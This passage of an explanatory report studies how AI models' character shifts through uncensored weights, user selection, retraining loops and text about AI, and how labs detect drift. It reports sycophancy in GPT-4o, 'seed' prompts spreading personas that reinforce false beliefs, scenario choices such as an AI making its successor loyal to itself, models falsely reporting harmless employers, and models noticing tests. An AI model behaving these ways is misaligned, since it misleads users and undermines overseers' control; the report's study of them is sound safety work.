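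Removing refusals doesn't make a model comply with everything. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74% of unsafe requests. Not everyone who builds on these models intends harm. Of 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model, 10a Labs classified 25% as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37% of the total.

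### What a developer controls after releasing the weights

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update within days because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers. A developer that has published a model's weights can release a better version but can't make users adopt it or delete the old one.

Removing an altered model from Hugging Face doesn't help much either, because users have repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of them, which had published 936, later disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models still circulate. The largest of the three takes public requests, so users help decide which altered models become easy to run.

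Ease of use also seems to matter more than the number of models available. One family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, offers it by default. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025 as Ollama matured, several months before the new tool increased the supply of models. If 10a Labs is right, the few accounts and programs that distribute altered models have more influence over their use than the thousand or so people who make them.

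A developer's curation sets only the starting point for an open model, though some of its effects are harder to undo than others. O'Brien and colleagues found that the effects of filtering knowledge out of pretraining data survived much more retraining than safeguards added later. Users also have little reason to remove traits that don't get in their way. An uncensored model may keep most of the original's manner, including any habit of flattery, because the user who altered it only wanted to stop the refusals.

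### Rebuilding GPT-4o on other models

GPT-4o's supporters, by contrast, wanted to preserve a model, but OpenAI hadn't released its weights, so some tried to recreate its manner on other models. The simplest method is to write a description of the persona, or have GPT-4o write one, and give it to another model at the start of a conversation. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) found that users quite often moved personas from ChatGPT to other companies' models, in many cases at the chatbot's suggestion.

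A description can reproduce a name, a tone and a shared history, but not GPT-4o's knowledge or the way it picked up on context, which some of the protesters in Wu's sample also valued. The new model's own training may also make the persona harder to maintain, particularly if its developer has tried to reduce flattery.

Fine-tuning an open model on saved conversations with GPT-4o would be a more lasting method, because it would put GPT-4o's manner into the model's weights. It is unclear how closely any existing imitations match GPT-4o, but a small research group showed in 2023 that a model can learn much of ChatGPT's manner from conversations at very little cost.

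### How a shared answer becomes training data

The Vicuna Team (2023) collected about 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted on the website ShareGPT. The team removed some that were inappropriate or of low quality and used the rest to fine-tune Meta's LLaMA model. Training took one day on eight chips and cost about $300. The new model, Vicuna, was trained to predict only the chatbot's side of each conversation, so it learned to imitate ChatGPT and not the users.

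GPT-4 then judged the models' answers to 80 questions and gave Vicuna 92% of ChatGPT's total score. The team called this test "non-scientific", and GPT-4 may have favoured answers that sounded like those of other OpenAI models. Vicuna was still poor at reasoning and mathematics, and the team said it hadn't done enough to make the model safe. Vicuna seems to have picked up ChatGPT's style more fully than its abilities or safeguards.

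ShareGPT users chose which conversations to post, and their choices can change what a model learns. Suppose a chatbot flatters in 20% of its conversations, and users post 3% of the flattering ones and 1% of the rest. Flattery then appears in 43% of the posts, and a model trained to imitate these posts will flatter about twice as often as the original. ShareGPT users may instead have favored clever or funny answers. The Vicuna Team didn't compare shared conversations with unshared ones, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

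Most posted answers would reach a training set indirectly. A user puts an answer on a forum or a company's website, and a crawler, a program that copies public pages, adds the page to a large archive. A developer downloads the archive, filters it and trains a model on what remains. The original chatbot and the new model may belong to different companies, so a flattering answer from ChatGPT could influence a model whose developer never rewarded flattery.

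Selection by users is easier to see with image generators. Midjourney ran a public Discord channel where a user typed a description, received several images and picked one to enlarge. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected about 4.7 million images from this channel, with their descriptions, in *JourneyDB*. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) explain in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that the generator offered four images at a time and that only the enlarged ones went into the collection.

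Choosing one image in four can greatly change how common a feature is. If 10% of the generator's images have dramatic lighting, and users pick such an image whenever they see one, then 34% of the chosen images will have it (1 − 0.9⁴). A new image generator trained on the collection would produce dramatic lighting more than three times as often as the original, even though nobody at Midjourney or on the research team would have asked for more of it.

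JourneyDB is an example of data that users selected. Sun and colleagues built it to train and test models that interpret images rather than generate them, so it doesn't show that users' choices changed a later generator. Ferbach and colleagues use JourneyDB to motivate theorems about what happens when developers repeatedly retrain models on such data. They also note that LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images that developers use to train image generators, already contains machine-made pictures.

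### How much of the web is machine-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from between January 2019 and August 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for pretraining. They ran software that detects AI writing and corrected for its errors, partly by checking how often it wrongly flagged pages from before 2022.

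The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Visokay and colleagues cite an analysis by the company Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. Both results can be true because the overall share keeps rising as new pages join or replace older ones that people wrote.

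Most of the growth came from little-known sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six groups by how many important sites link to them. In the group with the fewest such links, which includes small businesses and personal sites, 27.5% of pages contained AI text. In the group with the most, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, 11.6% did. AI text was also more common on English pages than on pages in other languages, and on .com sites than on government or university sites.

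The estimate of a quarter of pages can't be applied directly to a model's training data, because it includes pages where AI only edited a person's writing, and because developers filter what they collect and often give better sources more weight. Much of this text also has little to do with how an AI should behave. If the café owner has a chatbot write the café's website, a later model trained on it may learn the chatbot's phrasing, but not much about whether to warn people about bad plans.

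### Whether text about AI changes later models

Text that describes how AIs behave could have a more direct effect. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that science fiction had taught Claude some of its bad behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such text by comparing four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. Their training data differed only in its text about AI.

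The team trained one model on ordinary web text. For a second, it removed most text about AI, replacing about 9% of the pretraining documents. It trained the other two on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents that made up about 1% of all tokens, or roughly 5.5 billion. For one, these were stories, articles and papers about AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and for the other, they were similar documents about AIs behaving well.

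The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The scenarios were split into two sets, and the synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set only. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

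| What the model read about AI | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus 1% about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus 1% about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones and worked better than removing text about AI. The documents about good AIs often described the AI considering the harmful action and deciding against it. This fits the finding by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic that explaining a refusal had more effect than the refusal alone. The bad examples may have had less effect because ordinary web text already contains so many like them.

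All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on text about good AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about bad AIs was slightly safer than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that it had learned to recognise bad behaviour, which made the behaviour easier to train away.

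The timing of the documents also mattered. When the team added documents about good AIs only in the last 1% of pretraining, a tenth as much text worked almost as well. After fine-tuning, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% with the larger amount of text. Bad examples also had a more lasting effect when they came late. This favours developers over the public, because developers decide which text a model is trained on last.

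The researchers trained only one small model of each kind, without the extensive reinforcement learning that leading models go through. They tested the models by having them choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well in a long task. The good documents lowered scores on general tests by 2 to 4 points on average and didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

Even so, the results give a rough idea of how much users would have to write for a similar effect. If a typical post has 1,000 tokens, the full amount of text equals about 5.5 million posts. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 1% of the training data would be 100 million posts. But the effect may not depend on the percentage, since Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of planted documents whatever the model's size. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount of text could also change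 a model's general character.

### The spiral personas of 2025

In 2025, some ChatGPT users deliberately tried to influence later models in this way. Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. Many belonged to users who said they had "awakened" an AI, and who then filled their accounts with texts it had written about consciousness, recursion and, above all, spirals. Lopez calls the AI characters Spiral Personas.

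Nearly all the cases began after January 2025, and their number jumped around the start of April. Most started with GPT-4o. Lopez thinks the 27 March update was the main cause, because the jump came before the more notorious update in late April. ChatGPT's ability to remember past chats may also have contributed, though OpenAI didn't announce it until 10 April.

To spread the personas, users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in a stranger's chatbot, and tested which ones worked. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of the right kind. Users also saved "spores", longer files that each describe one persona so that it can continue in a new chat or on another company's model.

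Many users also published long manifestos, many of them explicitly meant to get the ideas into the training data of future models. When other Reddit forums removed the posts, users often set up forums of their own. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* describes moderators who quietly banned people claiming to have made an incredible discovery or created a god. Some of those banned may have been the same kind of case.

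Lopez sees many of the personas as parasites, because they reinforce users' false beliefs and lead those users to spread more personas. A commenter on the post objected that users may be acting out of misguided altruism, believing they are helping a conscious being in trouble. If so, the commenter argued, calling the texts infectious explains as little as describing Christianity without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that people can feel happy and generous while something harms them, and that many users also enjoyed the sense of importance the chatbot gave them.

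The commenter has the stronger point about how personas spread. A seed has no effect until someone pastes it into a chat, so predicting which seeds will spread requires knowing why people paste them. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, extends the parasite comparison and discusses what it would predict. Lopez's evidence can't settle the matter because it comes from one person's reading of public posts, without a count of cases or a comparison group.

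Nobody has shown that these posts changed a later model. GPT-5's response to the seeds isn't evidence that they did, since a prompt can bring out many characters that a model learned from older fiction and mystical writing. Lopez sees the same themes in the "spiritual bliss" that Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 sometimes expressed, so models may produce them without having been trained on the posts. Researchers could test whether the posts have an effect by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training data includes this material, as Tice and colleagues did with their documents.

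The phenomenon declined noticeably in August 2025, after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. Lopez urged developers to leave spiral texts out of future training data. This should be easier than filtering out flattery, because many of the texts contain rows of alchemical symbols that hardly anyone else uses. Filtering wouldn't stop people from pasting the seeds into models they have already downloaded.

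## What mathematical models say about repeated selection by both sides

JourneyDB, the collection of images that Midjourney's users picked, records one round of selection. A developer could train a new generator on such images, let users pick from its output, and repeat the process. Over many rounds of this cycle, called a retraining loop, small preferences can add up to a large change. In mathematical models of the loop, the long-run outcome depends mostly on how strongly each side selects and what other data the developer mixes in.

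### How one round of selection changes a model

Ferbach and colleagues start with a user who sees K outputs from the same model and picks one. Each output x has a reward r(x), which is higher if users like it more. The Bradley–Terry model extends from two answers to K:

P(the user picks x₁) = exp(r(x₁)) / (exp(r(x₁)) + exp(r(x₂)) + … + exp(r(x_K)))

Suppose a flattering reply to the café owner has a reward of 1 and a candid one has a reward of 0. If the owner sees one of each, they choose the flattering one 73% of the time. If they see one flattering reply and three candid ones, they choose the flattering one 48% of the time.

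The next model trains only on the picked answers, and the mathematics assumes that it reproduces their frequencies exactly. To find the new share of an answer x, we take the probability p_t(x) that the current model writes it in a given position, multiply by the chance that the user prefers it to the other K − 1 answers, and multiply by K because it could be in any position. This gives

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × H(x)

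H(x) = average of [K exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + the sum of exp(r) over the other K − 1 answers)]

The average runs over all the sets of other answers that the model might write. H(x) can't exceed K, so a user who sees four images at a time can make a favourite at most four times as common in one round. As K grows, chance differences between the sets even out, and H(x) approaches

exp(r(x)) / (the model's average of exp(r))

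The denominator is the same for every answer. With many candidates, each round therefore multiplies an answer's probability by a weight proportional to exp(reward).

One round raises the flattering reply's share from 50% to 62% if users choose between two answers, 68% if they choose among four, and 73% in the limit of unlimited choice. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) uses this limit to approximate large choice sets because it gives explicit formulas. The worked examples below also use it unless they give a value for K. Real users compare a limited number of answers, so those examples overstate how fast a real loop would move.

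After t rounds, the weights multiply to exp(t × r(x)). Ferbach and colleagues note that this is the formula for RLHF with β = 1/t. Ten rounds of selection therefore have the same effect as preference training with β = 0.1, which turned a 60% vote for flattery into 98% in the earlier café example. Users would carry out this training just by choosing what to keep, without anyone fitting a reward model.

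### What one group of users produces in the end

Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the loop continues without any other data, the model ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to each other. The average of exp(r) rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so the model can change quickly while users like some outputs much more than others, and it stops changing once they like all its outputs equally.

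Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, including aeroplanes. In each round, their generator made 50,000 images, and a selection rule kept 2,500 of them for retraining. When the rule favoured images that a classifier recognised as aeroplanes, the generator was producing almost nothing else within ten rounds.

In another run, the rule favoured any image the classifier could identify with confidence, whatever its class. Some classes still became much more common than others, probably because they were easier to classify. Similarly, users who pick clearly written answers could make a model sound more confident, if the clearest answers also tend to sound the most confident.

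### Two sides with different preferences

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) adds the developer as a second selector. In each round, the developer picks from a pool of outputs according to its own reward, and a new model learns from these picks. The public then picks from the new model's outputs by upvoting, sharing or otherwise engaging with them, and its picks join the dataset. Falahati and colleagues assume the original data eventually become a negligible part of this dataset.

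The models' predictions depend on whether the two sides share any favourites. A side's favourites are the outputs to which it gives the highest reward, so an output that scores 1.99 isn't a favourite if another scores 2.

| Preferences of the two sides | What survives in the long run |
|---|---|
| The same favourites | The shared favourites |
| Some favourites in common | Only those in common |
| No favourites in common | The developer's favourites, and among them only those the public likes best |

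Agreement between the two sides therefore doesn't preserve variety. Falahati and colleagues call this the "consensus trap" and suggest that some disagreement may be needed for a healthy range of outputs. But partial disagreement also narrows the range, because it removes outputs that only one side considers best.

The last row is the most relevant to flattery. If Falahati and colleagues are right, a developer that wants candour above all will get it however much the public prefers flattery, and the public will choose only among equally candid answers. They attribute this to the developer selecting first.

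### Testing the developer's advantage

The café example gives a different result. The following calculation uses invented rewards and is not from *The Alignment Game*. Suppose the model can give a candid reply, a flattering reply, or a "warm but candid" reply that praises the owner's effort but still warns that too few people pass the café.

| Reply | Developer's reward | Public's reward | Total | Share at start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds |
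|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 2 | 0 | 2 | 33% | 21% | 5% |
| Flattering | 0 | 2 | 2 | 33% | 21% | 5% |
| Warm but candid | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 33% | 58% | 91% |

If both sides' picks feed into the next model, the developer's selection multiplies each reply's probability by exp(developer's reward), and the public's multiplies it by exp(public's reward). A full round multiplies it by the exponential of the two rewards' sum. The order doesn't change the result, so selecting first gives no advantage, and the reply with the highest total reward becomes the most likely over repeated rounds. The theorem instead predicts that the candid reply will win, because it is the developer's only favourite.

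The result holds even when each side chooses between only two replies at a time. The warm but candid reply's share reaches 47% after one round and 75% after three. In this case, the order in which the sides select matters a little. After one round, the favourite of the side that selected first has a 28% share, compared with 25% for the other side's favourite.

Part of the problem may lie in how the paper sets up the loop. In its equations, the public's picks enter the dataset, but the next model depends only on the developer's picks. Read literally, the equations do make the candid reply win, but they give the public no influence. Two equally candid replies would keep their original proportions even if the public strongly preferred one. The public can refine the developer's choices only if its picks affect the next model, but then those picks can also outweigh the developer's. The predictions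 for shared favourites do hold when the two sides' rewards are added together, since an output that both sides rate highest also has the highest total.

The strength of each side's preference then decides the outcome. If we multiply the public's rewards by five, the totals are 2 for the candid reply, 10 for the flattering one and 9 for the warm but candid one. The flattering reply reaches 73% after one round and 95% after three. The effect would be the same if the public selected five times for every round by the developer, so a public that selects often can win even if each choice reflects only a mild preference.

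This also casts doubt on another of Falahati and colleagues' conclusions, that neither side can gain by misreporting its preferences. In the café example, the public gains by exaggerating. If it picks as though its preferences were five times as strong, it gets the flattering reply, which its true preferences value at 2, instead of the warm but candid one, which they value at 1.5.

The theorem's result holds again if the developer uses a hard filter that discards everything except its favourites, because the public can then choose only among those. If a looser filter removes only replies the developer scores below 1, the candid reply and the warm but candid reply both pass, and the warm one wins because the public prefers it.

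A leaky filter, however, acts only like a strong preference, which a large enough public reward can outweigh. Suppose the filter lets through one flattering reply in a hundred and every candid one. With a public reward of 2, the odds of a flattering reply over a candid one fall to about 7% of their previous value each round (0.01 × e²). With a public reward of 10, the odds grow about 220-fold each round, and flattering replies come to dominate despite the filter.

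### What the two experiments can show

Falahati and colleagues ran two experiments to support their theorems. In one, the outputs were points on a plane, and each side had its own circle of radius 1. Each side gave a reward of 1 to points inside its circle and −2 to points outside for each unit of distance from the edge. In each round, the developer picked 100 points, a simple statistical model learned from them and generated 200 more, and the public added 50 of these to the data. After 100 rounds with the circles' centres 3 units apart, the points had gathered in the developer's circle, on the side closest to the public's.

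That matches the theorem, but adding the rewards could produce the same result. The edge of the developer's circle closest to the public's circle earns 1 from the developer and −2 from the public, and the closest edge of the public's circle earns the reverse. Both total −1 and every other point scores lower, so either edge could win if the rewards are added. Doubling the public's rewards would be a better test, because the theorem would still predict the developer's circle, while addition would predict the public's, with a total of 0 against −3.

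The other experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and gave each side a preferred range of sentence lengths. The developer selected 1,000 sentences, the model trained on them and wrote 2,000 more, and the public selected 1,000 of those. When the two ranges didn't overlap, the average length moved towards the developer's range and then settled at around four words.

This supports the theorem only if four words was within the developer's preferred range, which the paper reports inconsistently. In the text, the developer preferred one to three words and the public five or six. In the caption to the results, the developer's range is three or four words. If the caption is right, four words is the longest length that fully satisfies the developer, as the theorem predicts. If the text is right, it is a compromise outside both ranges, which the theorem rules out.

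### Whether both sides' favourites can survive

Falahati and colleagues also present an impossibility theorem. It says that when the two sides have different favourites, a retraining loop can't have all of the following properties:

- Full coverage: outputs that only the developer likes best and outputs that only the public likes best both survive.
- Symmetric influence: swapping the two sides' rewards doesn't change the outcome.
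- Independence from the start: every initial model that can produce all the outputs leads to the same outcome.

These can conflict when there is a tie. If the café model gave only candid and flattering replies, each with a total of 2, both kinds would remain and neither side would have an advantage. But each kind's share of replies would never change, so the outcome would depend entirely on the initial model.

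In their abstract, Falahati and colleagues state the theorem for every recursive mechanism based on Bradley–Terry choice, a claim that seems too broad. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) analyses a loop in which one preference determines a share q of the choices and another determines the rest. Such a loop averages the weights, whereas selection in sequence multiplies them.

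Suppose the developer and the public each select half of the training data from the same pool, and the public's rewards are again five times as large. By the averaging formula, the model settles at about 42% candid and 58% flattering replies, and the warm but candid reply disappears. Candid replies survive because the developer's selection favours them very strongly when they are rare. The shares stay the same if the two sides' rewards are swapped or if the model starts from any other mixture of the three replies. This loop therefore has all three properties that, according to the theorem, cannot hold together.

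The way a developer combines its own choices with the public's can therefore matter as much as what each side wants. With the same rewards, selection in sequence leaves only flattery, while having each side select a separate half of the replies keeps both extremes and eliminates the compromise. When the public's rewards are at their original strength, the compromise eventually takes over under either arrangement, but it does so more slowly with separate halves. After three rounds, it makes up 38% of the replies with separate halves and 91% with selection in sequence.

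### How reference data limits drift

A developer can also add reference data to each round, meaning a fixed body of data that no user selection has touched. If users select a share η of the training data, and the rest is reference data, the update becomes

p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) + η × p_t(x) × H(x)

Here p_ref(x) is how common x is in the reference data. Suppose 95% of the responses in these data are candid and 5% are flattering, the first model produces them in the same proportions, and users multiply the odds of flattery by e (about 2.7) in each round.

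| Share of each round's data that users selected | Where flattery settles |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 20% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 28.5% |
| 80% | 70% |
| All | 100% |

Without reference data, the share of flattering answers passes 50% in the third round and 99% in the eighth. If reference data is included, the share stops rising when the new candid answers added each round exactly offset users' selection.

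Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, give a formula for this balance when users' preferences are fixed and K is large:

p(x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) × Z / (Z − η exp(r(x)))

Z is the settled model's average of exp(r). In the example where users select half the data, Z is about 1.49 and the formula gives the 28.5% in the table.

Reference data guarantee a minimum amount of candour, however strongly users prefer flattery. If half the training data are reference data, and 95% of those are candid, at least 47.5% of the next model's answers will be candid. But cleaner reference data can't always remove flattery. In the same example, even entirely candid reference data would leave flattery at about 21% of answers once the model had begun to produce it. Flattery would die out only if users selected less than about 37% (1/e) of the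 data. Above that level, their selection increases the share of flattering answers faster than the reference data reduce it.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how common any answer can become when users choose among a small number of answers, K, and select less than 1/K of the data. For example, if users choose among four answers and select a fifth of the data, no answer can become more than four times as common as in the reference data. If 5% of the reference answers were flattering, that share could rise to at most 20%. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, where users' selections made up one-third of the image mixture, the classes stayed in roughly equal proportions, while the average reward rose at first and then levelled off.

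### Malicious choices

The anchor works less well against people who deliberately pick bad outputs, for example to damage a competitor's model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) assumes that some users choose by a different reward from everyone else. The model still moves towards what ordinary users want if the two rewards are positively correlated, but it may not if they are negatively correlated.

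Wei and Zhang tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who ranked its ten image classes, with aeroplanes first. When the researchers reversed a random 20% of recorded preferences, the generator still made a reasonable number of images in the favoured classes. When they instead chose which 20% to reverse so as to do the most damage, it mostly made images from the classes that users liked least. Image quality didn't noticeably decline, so a test of quality alone would not have detected the change.

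Adding real images brought the generator closer to the mix of classes in those images, but not to what users preferred. This kind of defence is useful to a developer that wants to preserve candour and has candid reference data, but not to one that wants to learn users' tastes, because reference data can't recover the information that malicious choices have corrupted. Removing unusual choices could also help, but Wei and Zhang warn that it might discard the real preferences of minorities.

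### Models that learn from one another

A model may also train on outputs that users of another model selected. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that exchange data this way. If each round of training contains enough real data, both models settle into a stable state. But more human selection doesn't always bring a model closer to its own users' preferences.

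The team simulated this with two image generators, one for users who liked warm colours and one for users who liked cool ones. Half of each round's data was real, and half was generated images chosen according to these preferences. They then added 2,000 selected images to the 8,000 in each round for the warm-colour model. When no more than 30% of its generated data came from the other model, the extra selection improved its score with its own users. In a setting where a larger share came from the other model, the extra selection lowered that score because it brought in more images that suited the other model's users.

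Zhang and colleagues also construct a numerical example in which people select in the right direction but the interaction between the models reverses the effect. This example is weaker evidence because retraining wouldn't reach the stable state it describes, since any deviation from that state would grow by a factor of about 1.6 in each full cycle. But similar reversals are mathematically possible in loops that do settle.

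Exchanging data between models doesn't always have much effect. In another experiment, one small language model summarised long articles while the other rephrased short texts, and each trained only on data from the other's task. Their scores on their own tasks barely changed. For a developer that wants a candid adviser, personal advice from other chatbots may therefore be a bigger risk than the much larger amount of machine-written marketing text on the web.

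### When the model changes what users like

All these results so far assume that preferences stay fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues let users' preferences move towards whatever the model produces:

new preference = (1 − β) × old preference + β × the model's average output

The preference and the output are each a list of numbers describing features such as tone or subject. The constant β sets how fast people adapt and is unrelated to the β in RLHF.

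Without reference data, a small initial lead can decide the outcome. Suppose users initially like candour and flattery in proportion to how often they encounter them. If 60% of replies are flattering at the start, users slightly prefer flattery and select more of it, and the next model strengthens their preference. If only 40% are flattering, the same process leads to candour. Users end up liking what they get in either case, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't show that they could have ended up liking the opposite.

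The CIFAR-10 experiment started with a generator that produced each class about 10% of the time. When simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose to more than 95% of images in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, cats became dominant. With 90% reference data, both starting preferences led to nearly equal proportions of all ten classes.

Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data always lead to a single outcome, but their proof requires far more reference data than the experiments needed. At the strength of preference used in the experiments, the proof covers only loops in which users select less than about one ten-billionth of the data. With a preference one-fifth as strong, the limit is still only about 0.3%. The team notes that its constants are worst-case values. The evidence that one-tenth user-selected data is safe therefore comes from the experiments,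 not the theorem.

Choosing the reference data carefully can also make the anchor cheaper. Wei and colleagues wanted four of the classes to keep a share of at least 8% each, and assumed that images of those classes cost more to collect. A uniform reference set didn't achieve this when it made up half the data, but did when it made up 80%, at a cost of 65,600 units per round. A set with more of the expensive classes achieved it while making up only 33% of the data, at a cost of 44,043 units. Similarly, a developer worried about flattery might concentrate its reference data on the situations where users reward flattery most, such as feedback on their own plans.

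The team cites experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted users' opinions, so it is plausible that preferences adapt. But nobody has measured β for a chatbot's manner, and it could be negative for some people, such as users who tire of constant praise. That would slow or reverse the loop.

### What real training does differently

The formulas treat each answer as a separate item whose share depends on its own reward. Real models generalise, so training on flattering replies about business plans may also make a model flatter people about their poems. Selecting one answer can therefore also change answers that no user has judged, across many other prompts.

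In the formulas, selection also can't create anything new. If the café model had never written a warm but candid reply, the two sides could only have chosen between candour and flattery. A real model, however, can combine things it learned separately, and a developer can write the missing replies.

Order matters more in real training than in the calculation with large K. Experiments by Tice and colleagues suggest that text can have more effect late in training, a stage developers control. Multiplying the weights leaves out this advantage. Falahati and colleagues could be right that the developer has more influence, but for a different reason than the one they give.

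Preferences and rules also change before a loop can run for long. For instance, by the time web text reaches a new model, the developer may have changed its filters and rewards. Long-run results are therefore less useful than results for the first few rounds, when the initial model still has a large effect.

The Bradley–Terry model simplifies people's preferences by assuming they are consistent, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It treats each choice as a comparison between alternatives, but people who post an answer online may never have compared it with another. Most of these models also represent the public by one average reward, although users disagree about flattery.

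The largest uncertainty is how much user-selected output reaches later models. A developer that trains on user ratings sets the public's influence when it decides how heavily to weight them. No one sets the influence the public has through outputs that spread across the web, so a developer would have to estimate it before choosing a safe amount of reference data.

None of the experiments measured it. They used small models, and formulas or classifiers made the choices in place of people. A more realistic test would put a language model through several rounds of selection by real users and according to a developer's written principles, with different amounts of reference data. Varying how often users select could also show whether the developer's favourite always survives or is displaced once users select strongly enough.

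## How laboratories detect unwanted change and correct it

A developer can notice that a model's character has changed without knowing how much users contributed. The developer can look for signs in the training data, in tests before release and in real conversations afterwards. Each check misses something, and several are less reliable with recent models, which can detect when they are being tested.

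### Screening training data with persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, examines how a model processes each training example. This can reveal examples that teach flattery indirectly, which a filter for flattering words would miss. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that tracks a single trait, such as sycophancy, whereas the Assistant Axis tracks distance from the model's usual character as a whole.

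To compute the vector, the researchers give an AI model the trait's name and a short description. It writes pairs of opposing system prompts, one asking for flattery and the other for candour, and a set of questions. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and an AI judge discards answers that don't show the intended behaviour. The researchers then average the activations over the remaining answers in each group and subtract:

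v = average for flattering answers − average for candid answers

To screen a training example, they compare the answer in the data with the answer the model would have written itself:

score = (h_data − h_own) · v / |v|

Here h_data and h_own are the average activations for the two answers. Subtracting h_own accounts for prompts that call for warmth. Suppose the data contain a glowing reply to the café owner that measures 6 along the vector, while the model's own reply measures 2. The example scores 4 and is worth checking. A reply congratulating someone on passing an exam might also measure 6, but if the model's own reply would measure 5.5, the example scores only 0.5 and would teach the model little.

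Chen and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The further a model's activations moved along a trait's vector during fine-tuning, the more strongly the model tended to show that trait afterward, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. The researchers also scored real chat datasets. Models fine-tuned on the highest-scoring examples became more sycophantic than those fine-tuned on random examples, even after an AI filter had removed the openly sycophantic ones. Many of the high-scoring examples were romantic or sexual role play, which a person looking for flattery might well have missed.

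The method finds only traits that someone has thought to name. It also requires the model's own answer to every prompt, which is practical for a fine-tuning set but takes a lot of compute for a very large one. Because it scores examples one at a time, it could miss problems that arise only when two batches are combined, as in the experiment with German answers for Michael.

### Sycophancy tests

A sycophancy test gives a finished model many prompts that invite unjustified agreement and counts how often the model agrees. One common design asks the same question with and without the user's opinion and checks whether the answer changes. A good test also includes users who are right, because otherwise a model that contradicted every user would get a perfect score.

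OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, but had one by August 2025. The company's system card for GPT-5, which describes how it tested the model, reported sycophancy scores of 14.5% for GPT-4o, 5.2% for the main version of GPT-5 and 4.0% for the version that reasons before answering.

Gradual drift is harder to see than a drop that large. Suppose one update raises flattery from 5% to 7% of conversations. A test with 500 conversations for each version would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Finding it four times out of five would take about 2,200 conversations for each version. If the developer compares each update only with the one before it, several such increases in a row could go unnoticed, so the developer should also compare with a much older version.

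Many tests also use short conversations with an anonymous user. The SycoDrift experiments showed that a one-paragraph profile of the user can increase unjustified agreement, so a model can pass these tests and still flatter people whose chats it remembers.

### Automated audits

An audit searches for problems that a fixed list of questions does not cover. Anthropic released its auditing tool, Petri, as free software in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the model encourages a user's grandiose beliefs". An AI model called the auditor then invents a scenario, plays the user and fakes the results of any tools the tested model uses. It can also go back and try a different line of conversation. A second model, the judge, scores the transcripts for many kinds of behaviour, including sycophancy and encouragement of delusions.

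Petri lets researchers try hundreds of scenarios with little effort, and because the auditor adapts to the replies, it can follow up a small lapse until it becomes a large one. Its results still depend on the researchers' instructions and on two AI models that may have the same blind spots as the one they are auditing. In an early trial with 14 models, some tried to report an employer for "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as putting clean water into the sea. They seemed to be reacting more to the scenario's resemblance to a scandal than to any harm, so it is hard to predict from such scenarios what a model would do in a real company.

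Testing longer conversations can also reveal changes that single questions miss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model's mental health results were comparable to those of Opus 5. In tests with several turns, the new model handled conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 but did worse on surveillance and influence operations, changes that a single average score would have hidden.

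### Testing by hand

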